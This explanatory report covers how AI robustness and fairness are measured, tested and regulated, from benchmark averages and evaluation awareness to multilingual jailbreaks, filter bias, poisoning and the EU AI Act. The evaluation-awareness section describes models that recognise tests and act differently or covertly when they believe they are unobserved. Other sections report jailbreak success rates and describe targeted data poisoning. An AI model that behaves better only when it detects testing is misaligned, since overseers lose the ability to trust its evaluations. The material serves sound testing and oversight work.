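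A benchmark's average can be precise and still describe few of its parts. If 90% of a biology test is about microbes, a model that knows nothing about plants can score well. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of this problem called HARMONY. They group questions on which a model behaves similarly, then give each group i a weight

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

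where wᵢ is the group's share of the questions, aᵢ is the model's accuracy on it, μ is the overall accuracy and b is a scale based on how much the accuracies vary. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, they calculate

HARMONY = −(sum of pᵢ × log pᵢ) / log k

where k is the number of groups. The result is near 1 when the weight is spread evenly and near 0 when one group dominates.

The study applied HARMONY to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. On benchmarks with high HARMONY, removing very similar questions barely changed the models' accuracy. On those with low HARMONY, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA, accuracy often shifted significantly. Larger models performed more evenly in two model families and less evenly in two others.

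HARMONY isn't a substitute for worst-group accuracy. If a benchmark has two groups of equal size, and a model scores 60% on one and 100% on the other, both scores are equally far from the 80% average. The groups therefore get equal weights and HARMONY is a perfect 1, although the average is 20 points off for each group. If the groups instead make up 90% and 10% of the questions and the model scores 80% on both, HARMONY is only 0.47, even though the average is exactly right for both. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a supplement to separate results for each part, which a buyer should ask for first.

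### Leaked questions and recognised tests

More tests reduce random error but can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score about 84%. With 10,000 questions, the confidence interval extends less than a point either side of that score, so it excludes the true value. Leaked test items weaken safety tests in the same way. If a developer has trained a model to refuse half of a set of 300 harmful requests and it refuses all 300, only the other 150 refusals count as evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 2% instead of 1%.

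A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if it has never seen the questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real conversations. Given one test and one real conversation, the models would rate the test as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, and all three companies have since released stronger models. These figures are probably an upper limit on how well the tested models recognise tests without being asked. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones internally.

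There is less agreement about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A model may behave better under observation, or it may take more risks because it treats the situation as a simulation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

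A hypothetical model fails 0.1% of the time when it classifies a situation as a test and 1% of the time otherwise. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests and misclassifies 5% of real uses as tests, it will fail 0.19% of the time in testing and 0.96% in use. The rule of three, the confidence intervals and the forecasts would all apply to the 0.19% rate. If the model correctly classified every test, millions of clean results would provide no evidence about the 1% failure rate.

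Testers can try to make tests harder for a model to recognise, for example by having it rewrite the final reply in a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style still affected the results, even after they replaced the last nine messages. In 2025 Tim Tian Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved as it did with real users. Outside testers can't do this with a commercial model unless the developer gives them access to its internals.

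## Do protections against manipulation work equally well for every group?

Protections against manipulation often work less well for some groups than for others. Adversarial training helps most with categories that were already easy to classify. Chatbot safeguards can be weaker in languages with little text online, and filters can flag harmless posts in one dialect more often than in another. An average attack success rate hides these differences, just as average accuracy does.

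### Adversarial training and the hardest categories

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, gave an early description of the problem. They trained one kind of network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and compared its error rates for different categories:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
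| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 40.8% | 34.3% |

On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, adversarial training protected about two thirds of the car images but only 17% of the cat images, and it tripled the error rate on unaltered cat images. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each category, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the gap.

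An invented example shows how the gap can arise. A classifier uses one measurement to tell harmless moles from malignant ones, with equal numbers of each. The harmless moles cluster around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the malignant ones are spread around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can shift any measurement by 1. The cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34 without an attack and 0.24 under attack, with these error rates:

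| Cut-off | Harmless | Malignant | Harmless, under attack | Malignant, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | 5% | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.24 | 1% | 19% | 11% | 35% |

The second cut-off lowers the average error under attack from 25% to 23%, so training for robustness would lead to it. But it also makes the classifier miss more malignant moles, with or without an attack. The average error still falls because the attack pushes many of the tightly clustered harmless moles past the old cut-off, and moving the cut-off prevents more of these errors than it adds missed malignant moles. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for data with many measurements.

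In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 defended CIFAR-10 models. They scored each category based on how much an attacker must change an image to alter the model's answer. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four.

They also found that models with higher average scores tended to have wider gaps between categories. But the model with the highest average (0.526) also had the highest score for its worst category (0.335). The model with the narrowest gap averaged only 0.105 and scored 0.047 on its worst category, so choosing it for its small gap would make scores more equal by lowering them. The scores also depend on how confident a model is in its answers, which makes comparisons between models less exact.

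Most remedies emphasise the weak categories more during training. Xu and colleagues either gave more weight to errors on these categories or trained on larger alterations of their images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a method that instead penalises differences in accuracy between categories. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes another, which shifts robustness between similar categories. This might make the system more robust for cats and less robust for dogs, which may be worthwhile if mistakes about cats are more serious.

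### From categories to people

A gap between image categories, such as cats and cars, doesn't necessarily mean a gap between groups of people. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) tested the effect on men and women, using models that predicted from census records who earned more than $50,000 a year. The models didn't receive people's sex. The attack slightly altered six numbers in each record, such as age and working hours.

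The table shows results for a small neural network, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. The gap is the share of men predicted to be high earners minus the share of women, in percentage points.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy under attack | Gap | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 |
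| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 |

Adversarial training didn't widen the gap between groups in this case. It prevented most of the widening that the attack would have caused, but left the original gap almost unchanged. Limiting the gap during training roughly halved it, but lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

As a side effect, the limit reversed the gap between men and women. Under attack, the adversarially trained network recognised male high earners about 10 points more often than female ones without the limit, but about 10 points less often with it. These figures varied by about 5 points between runs, but the reversal also appeared in the other model, a logistic regression. With the strictest limit, that model's balanced accuracy under attack was 59.0%, compared with 64.1% for a version with no defence.

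Adversarial training can also affect small groups by changing how much a model relies on a shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed a simplified case in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Training on altered data could increase reliance on the shortcut if it was easier to learn than the reliable clue. But when the shortcut was only moderately misleading, training on data with small changes to every feature often reduced reliance on it. The experiments used artificial data, so developers would still need to measure the effect on real groups.

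### Refusals in different languages

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into several low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a 79% success rate against GPT-4, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. For the 79% figure, a request counted as successful if it worked in any of the low-resource languages, so the rate for each language was lower.

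Translation alone is much less effective against newer commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tried 47 requests on seven models from 2024 and 2025, in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. They contrast this with 83% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili in 2023. The 83% figure probably comes from a test that added a jailbreak instruction to each request, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement.

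Longer conversations were much more successful. Marx and Dunaiski first ran 55 of them automatically, using machine translation for the African languages, and then had people conduct them and adapt to the models' replies:

| | English | Afrikaans | Kiswahili | isiZulu | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 72.7% | 69.4% | 62.3% | 49.1% | 45.7% |
| Human testers | 88.1% | 89.4% | 63.3% | 61.7% | 58.0% |

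The models seem safest in isiXhosa and isiZulu, but they also gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in those languages. The conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already worked in English, which favours high success rates in English. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But translation quality can't explain the whole difference between the two rows, because human testers also did 15 points better in English, where there was nothing to translate. The human testers tried only three of the seven models.

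Small downloadable models show a much larger gap between languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 18 languages. With plain translation, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 8% in the five best-resourced languages to nearly 80% in the five least-resourced. The rate in those five least-resourced languages was about 55% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 35% for Cohere's Aya Expanse. But the study counted an attack as successful whenever its automated judge didn't classify the reply as a refusal, after removing replies with basic faults such as being in the wrong language. A fluent but useless answer could therefore count as a success.

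Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in ten African languages because their replies were linguistically inadequate, not because they refused. This offers little lasting protection, since a developer who improves a model's Yoruba without improving its refusals may make it more dangerous in that language.

Azime and colleagues also tested guardrail models, which can serve as input classifiers. Nearly half scored 53.1% or less on a measure that combines missed threats and false alarms. The test had about as many safe requests as unsafe ones, so guessing would score about 50%. Models that were better at recognising harmful requests often had larger performance gaps between English and African languages, perhaps because the weakest models were close to guessing in English too.

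Government institutes have tested multilingual safeguards together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, led by Singapore, of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. Resistance to jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the replies to jailbreak attempts were acceptable for at least one model. Both models handled privacy requests better in some other languages than in English.

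The institutes also compared an automated judge with the human reviewers. The two disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. These disagreements are as large as the differences between languages, so a test that relied on the judge alone could show a false gap between languages or hide a real one. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which may be more consistent.

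### Harmless speech that filters flag

A filter can also burden one group by blocking its harmless messages. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a widely used collection of tweets wrongly labelled about 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with about 9% of those by white users. Many of the people who labelled the training tweets had misjudged the dialect themselves.

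*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the problem persists in a widely used toxicity model, which gave text in African American English average toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as text in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. These ratios compare average scores, not false positive rates, which depend on the threshold a website chooses for removing posts. If typical scores were 0.05 for standard American English and 0.09 for African American English, a site with a threshold of 0.5 might treat both groups alike, while one with a threshold of 0.07 would remove most posts in African American English.

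Toxicity classifiers can wrongly flag harmless comments that mention identity. If most training comments with the word "gay" are insults, a model may learn to treat the word itself as toxic and flag someone who mentions being gay. The same can happen when members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves. Developers can test for this by swapping identity words in harmless sentences and checking whether the toxicity score changes. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, cite evidence that making text classifiers robust to such substitutions can also make them fairer.

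Bias can also enter a chatbot before anyone adds a filter to it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that the filters developers use to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Later in training, developers often score a chatbot's answers with a reward model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for text in this dialect, and often scored it lower than equivalent text in mainstream English. A chatbot trained on those scores could learn to avoid the dialect.

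### Attacks aimed at one group

In 2021, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison training data to make a system fail for one chosen group, with little effect on everyone else.

Suppose the group makes up 2% of users, and an attack cuts the system's accuracy for them from 95% to 55%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, to 94.2%. If the developer checks 1,000 random cases a week, measured overall accuracy will often change that much by chance. About 20 of those cases will come from the affected group, and the number of correct answers among them will fall from about 19 to 11. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, so 20 cases are enough to detect it. But the developer has to be tracking that group separately, and an attacker could choose one that nobody tracks.

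Efforts to help a small group can make that group easier to attack. For example, if an attacker mislabelled an image of a waterbird on land in Waterbirds, equal sampling would make that image count about 21 times as much as it otherwise would. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes a related risk for trained models. Some fairness methods leave examples closer, on average, to the boundary between two answers, so a smaller change to an input can flip the result.

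### Do fairness and robustness have to conflict?

Some of the conflict would remain even with unlimited data. In the mole example, the measurements of malignant and harmless moles overlap, so any cut-off that catches more malignant moles also misclassifies more harmless ones. More of the same measurements wouldn't help, but a second measurement that separated the two kinds better would. In the census records, a larger share of men than women earned over $50,000, so even a perfect predictor would label a larger share of men as high earners, and closing that gap must reduce its accuracy. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves more generally that errors even the best available model can't avoid force a trade-off between fairness and overall performance.

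Other gaps arise because a model is trained on too few examples. A second theorem in the same paper shows that a large gap between groups can occur even when every label is correct and a perfect rule exists. With a limited sample, several rules may fit the training data equally well but differ greatly in how they treat a small group. This is a worst-case result, so a developer can't use it to predict how large the gap will be in a particular dataset.

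Shah and colleagues' scores suggest that more data can help the weakest category. Two of their models came from the same team, and one was trained on extra images. The worst category's score was 0.288 with the extra images and 0.046 without. Differences in confidence probably exaggerate that gain, since overall accuracy under attack rose only from 74.5% to 80.5%. The gap between the best and worst categories also grew, from 0.121 to 0.348, so the result would be a success for someone who wanted a minimum level of protection for every category, but not for someone who wanted equality.

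### Testing each group against each attack

To find uneven protection, testers have to try each kind of attack on each group. Rivas and Frank did this for two groups at several attack strengths. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) reports separate results for Black and white people under attack, including attacks meant to make a model's decisions less equal rather than less accurate.

A similar test of a chatbot might produce the following results, which are invented. The first three columns show attack success rates, and the last two show problems with harmless requests.

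| Users' language | Direct harmful request | Long conversation | Planted instruction | Harmless requests refused | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 1% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| African American English | 1% | 6% | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| Kiswahili | 2% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| isiZulu | 2% | 4% | 9% | 5% | 30% |

The average attack success rate is just under 4%, but planted instructions in isiZulu succeed 9% of the time. The chatbot resists attacks equally well in both kinds of English, but it refuses harmless requests from speakers of African American English nearly four times as often. The low attack success rate for long conversations in isiZulu isn't reassuring, because so many replies in that language are unusable.

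Such a test takes a lot of work. Showing that the success rate is below 1% for each of the 12 combinations of language and attack would take about 3,600 independent attempts with no successes. Testers also need fluent speakers to adapt the attacks. In Marx and Dunaiski's study, automated conversations in isiXhosa succeeded 12 points less often than those conducted by native speakers, so a tester who only ran English attacks through a translator could have thought the models safer than they were.

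## What do law and standards require developers to show?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to test them, state how accurate they are and keep monitoring them after release, but it lets the companies choose most of the tests and pass marks. Technical standards should eventually supply the detail, though the European standards on robustness and cybersecurity are still drafts. The United States has no general law of this kind and relies on voluntary guidance and on regulators of particular products.

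The Act's robustness rules cover two classes of high-risk system. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The second is AI that is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must check the product before sale. Most chatbots and coding agents belong to neither class. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, which include testing their models by attacking them.

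### Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text of the Act's main robustness provision. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. It gives no figures, and does not specify what range of changes a system must withstand or how much performance it may lose.

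Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under paragraph 3, the provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A hospital buying the skin-lesion classifier should therefore find the starting accuracy there, which was missing from the brochure.

Paragraph 4, which deals with accidents, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, as happened when a hospital's alarms changed the records used for retraining.

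Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient when unauthorised third parties exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

### Foreseeable misuse, data and groups

Article 9 requires providers to estimate the risks a system poses when used for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker of a fracture detector for adults must therefore consider the risks of a hospital using it on a child. Providers must test the system against metrics and thresholds they chose beforehand, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

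Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people and places the system is meant for. A company that trained a skin lesion classifier almost entirely on images of light skin and sold it across Europe would struggle to meet this duty, although the Act sets no minimum share for any group.

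Article 13 requires the instructions to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, and known circumstances that could lower them. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The technical file that providers keep for regulators must include accuracy for specific groups without that qualification, so a regulator may see figures that a hospital doesn't. Neither document has to report results for each group under each condition, so both could omit a system's failure on one group when a particular camera is used.

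### Later dates and a long grace period

In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Class of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

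The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the official text. The amendment does not change Article 15 itself. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and national authorities that were not yet ready.

A company that sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old design, even when a significant change would make it more robust.

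The amendment also makes it easier to test for unequal performance. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data isn't enough, but they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Other developers may do the same under similar conditions, though the new article doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

### Accidents, attacks and undefined words

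*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) shows that the Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. In Article 15, the term covers accidental causes of failure, while deliberate causes fall under cybersecurity. Researchers would use "robustness" for both fog on a camera lens and a sticker designed to fool the camera, but the Act treats the sticker as a cybersecurity problem.

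Article 15 requires more of providers for accidents than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, and paragraph 4 requires organisational measures while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because providers have less control over attacks. But a provider often can't tell which paragraph applies. If a car misreads a stop sign covered in graffiti, it may be unclear whether the vandal meant to fool cars. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act adds to the confusion because it also covers accidental threats, and a certificate under that law can count as evidence of compliance with Article 15.

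Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity. Jailbreaks only partly fit that category, because paragraph 5 is about unauthorised third parties and the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually an authorised user.

The Act also regulates whole systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. Suppose a lesion classifier catches 90% of the malignant lesions it receives, but the program that crops the photographs cuts out 5% of the malignant lesions. The system catches 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component separately and combine the results. Providers should also test the complete system, because components can interact. For example, the cropping program might fail most often on the lesions that the classifier is most likely to miss.

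The Act doesn't define "consistent" performance either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could count as consistent, but variance ignores the order of the results. A system whose monthly accuracy alternates between 92% and 88% for six months has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. A system whose accuracy falls by one point a month, from 93% to 88%, has a standard deviation of only 1.7. The second system is more consistent by this measure, even though it is getting worse and needs repair.

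Providers also choose the accuracy metric, and some metrics can stay the same when performance gets worse. In the earlier example, a flagged patient became much less likely to be sick when the disease became rarer, but a provider that declared only accuracy could truthfully report no change.

### Standards that are still drafts

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the European Commission's request, that turns legal duties into specifications. Companies don't have to use it, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, an authority that disagrees must then prove that the system doesn't meet them. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with an original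 deadline of April 2025.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them in a joint committee. International standards from ISO/IEC can help with testing, but they give this legal protection only if Europe adopts them and the Commission cites them.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
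| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness tests for neural networks | Published in 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods, which aim at proof | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft of December 2025 |

The status of prEN 18229-2, the most important standard for robustness, is uncertain. Serbia's national standards body closed its comment period on the draft on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). The committee appears to be splitting the draft in two, since DIN now lists separate parts on accuracy and robustness. The Act's new dates are fixed, so providers may have to comply before the robustness standard is finished.

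The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is further along. It went to national standards bodies for comment and a vote on 7 May 2026. The draft covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack named in Article 15. Under its testing clauses, providers identify the relevant attacks, state what they assume the attacker knows and apply acceptance criteria, which amounts to much of a threat model. The drafters warn that the measures can't guarantee protection against every attack. Providers may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if they can justify the alternative.

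A faster procedure may help. Under changes that begin in the last quarter of 2026, a draft that passes this stage will normally be published without a further formal vote, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*. The Commission still has to review each published standard before citing it.

The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods is more specific about process than the Act. Testers must set thresholds in advance and try meaningful combinations of changes, such as noise together with poor light, as well as single changes. If a network continues to learn, they must test each updated version on both old and new data, which would catch a model that performs worse on last year's patients after adapting to this year's. But the series covers only neural networks, while the Act also covers other kinds of AI.

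### General rules or rules for each use?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave too many choices to the provider. Suppose two companies sell lesion classifiers. One adds faint random noise to its test photographs and accepts a fall of 5 points, while the other tests its classifier with five cameras and accepts a fall of 3. Both set their thresholds in advance, write down their reasons, and conclude that their product is robust. A hospital can't compare the two products, and the first company still doesn't know how its classifier performs with different cameras.

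Tamponi and colleagues say the choice of tests should depend on the use, the data and the kind of model, and propose several layers of standards to achieve this. General standards would define terms and principles. Standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks at each stage of a system's life and list suitable methods. A shared repository would hold benchmarks, good practices and lessons from regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision. Providers could propose new methods for the repository, which would keep the tests more current than those in a printed standard.

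General rules have advantages, however. They cover a new use from the first day, before anyone has written a standard for it. A company that sells the same software to banks and employers can follow one procedure instead of two. A fixed list of tests can also become outdated quickly, as ImageNet-C did once models were trained on web images that included many blurred pictures. Developers may also train for the listed tests and neglect everything else. The European committee is already late with its general standards, so dozens of specialised ones could take many years.

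Specialised standards make the most sense in fields where the important changes are well known and many companies sell similar products. For skin-lesion classifiers, requiring tests on at least several cameras, all skin tones and one hospital outside the training data would remove most of the arbitrariness in the example. Providers could still add their own tests. For a new kind of product, the most a standard can usefully require is probably that providers choose tests and justify their choice.

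### Testing a detector of false reports

In a non-binding guide for companies, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) works through the example of a system that classifies written complaints as true or false. The system's worst mistake is to label a true complaint as false, because nobody then deals with it properly. The risk analysis also includes the risk that particular words might trigger a classification on their own.

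The company tests for this in four steps:

1. Select equal numbers of reports labelled true and false.
2. Take a broad general list of Spanish words.
3. Make altered copies of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words.
4. Study how the system's answers differ between the originals and the copies.

The test can reveal that a classification depends on one word, but only with enough copies. Each copy of a 200-word report has 10 changed words, so any particular word changes in 5% of copies. With 20 copies, the chance that at least one of them changes the crucial word is 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 60 copies.

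It is much worse at finding words that would cause trouble if someone added them. If the list has 10,000 words and the company draws from it at random, any given word appears in about one copy in 1,000. The company would need about 3,000 copies for a 95% chance of trying that word at least once. Searching deliberately for influential words would work better, just as deliberately chosen changes to an image reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does.

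Random changes also don't reproduce the ways people's reports differ, such as when a victim writes Spanish as a second language, dictates the report or tells the story out of order. The test could therefore miss a system that labels true reports from one group of victims as false. Some changes will alter the facts or turn a sentence into nonsense, and in those cases a different answer isn't necessarily an error. And because the test measures stability, a system that labelled every report false would pass. The company also needs accuracy figures, with rejected true complaints counted separately.

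In a second check that AESIA adds, the company builds a function that classifies a control group of reports exactly, using only the frequency of certain words, and compares the system's answers with the function's. Agreement would offer little reassurance, because the original worry was that the system depends on particular words. A function that counts words also can't distinguish "my brother followed the man" from "the man followed my brother". Disagreement outside the control group would at least show which reports a person should read.

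AESIA recognises that these tests cover only reports similar to those selected, and advises companies to make them as extensive as possible. The 5% test can find crude faults early in development with little effort, but it would be weak evidence of robustness for a system whose output determines whether a victim is believed.

### Practice in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. It recommends that organisations describe the context of use, measure and manage the risks, and assign responsibility. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". A company can test for this, but not for performance under "any circumstances", the wording in the ISO/IEC definition.

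Many medical devices need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance both overall and for subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race or the equipment used. It also recommends that they describe how they will monitor performance after release. Such guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that leaves out these results risks questions from the FDA and a delay in authorisation.

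The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes. The manufacturer states what it may alter, how it will test each update and what result the update must achieve. Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a system that keeps learning changes in ways the provider specified in the original assessment. For medical devices, American practice is therefore quite close to European law, but it is much less demanding for software that ranks job applicants.

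### Monitoring after release

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. That is only three months before the first group of duties begins.

A useful log records, for each case, the model version, the site and equipment, the answer and its confidence, and whether the system declined to answer. It also records what the human user did next, because a doctor who treats a patient after an alarm changes the outcome. It notes missing inputs as well. In another of AESIA's examples, a system that recommends employees for promotion lists everyone about whom it has less information than average, so that staff can fill the gaps. The Act generally requires logs to be kept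 for at least six months, but a bank that waits three years to learn whether a borrower repays needs to keep them much longer.

While they wait for outcomes, monitors can watch the inputs for drift. Banks often use the population stability index, which divides cases into categories and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of photographs from one camera rises from 20% to 40%, and the share from all others falls from 80% to 60%, the index is 0.14 + 0.06, or about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.1 deserve attention and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift. The index doesn't measure whether the change did any harm and, like any check on inputs alone, misses pure concept shift.

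The system's outputs can also help reveal a change in the disease rate. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 26% of patients when 20% are sick, and 11.6% when 2% are. A clinic can calculate the new disease rate from the share of patients flagged, but only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. If the model has started to fail, the clinic may wrongly conclude that fewer patients are sick.

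Early outcomes can mislead unless monitors compare cases of the same age. Suppose 8% of a bank's older loans defaulted within three years, and a fifth of those defaults came in the first six months. If 2% of the new loans have defaulted after six months, they may look safer than the old ones, but if they follow the same pattern, 10% will default within three years. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

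The most direct way to detect a fall in accuracy is for experts to label a random sample of cases promptly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, they need about 320 cases, which takes eight weeks at 40 a week. If a group makes up 5% of that sample, the same check for the group alone would take about three years, so monitors should sample more cases from small groups. They also have to allow for repeated checks, because a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

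A provider with reason to believe that its system no longer complies with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An organisation using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act gives no performance figure for either step. The thresholds used before release are a natural choice, since ISO/IEC's draft requires regular checks against them in operation, with more frequent checks where the risk is higher. AESIA suggests that a system should alert the people responsible when robustness is at risk, and shut down automatically if they don't respond within a safe time.

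Monitors also have to decide how certain they must be before they stop a system. Suppose the provider of the lesion classifier promised at least 87% sensitivity, and the classifier catches 82 of 100 malignant lesions in a monitoring sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 90%, so the sample doesn't establish whether the classifier still meets the 87% floor. A provider could reasonably keep a film recommender running while it collected more data, but it should restrict the cancer classifier until it can show that the classifier meets the floor again, because waiting for proof of failure means missing more cancers.

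If the misses all come from one camera, the clinic can stop using that camera and keep the rest of the service running, as Waymo kept its cars off some roads when flooding was likely. If the whole system has to stop, someone else must read the photographs. A clinic with no dermatologist available could do more harm by switching off a classifier that catches 82% of cancers than by keeping it. The provider and the clinic should therefore arrange and test a fallback before the system goes into use.
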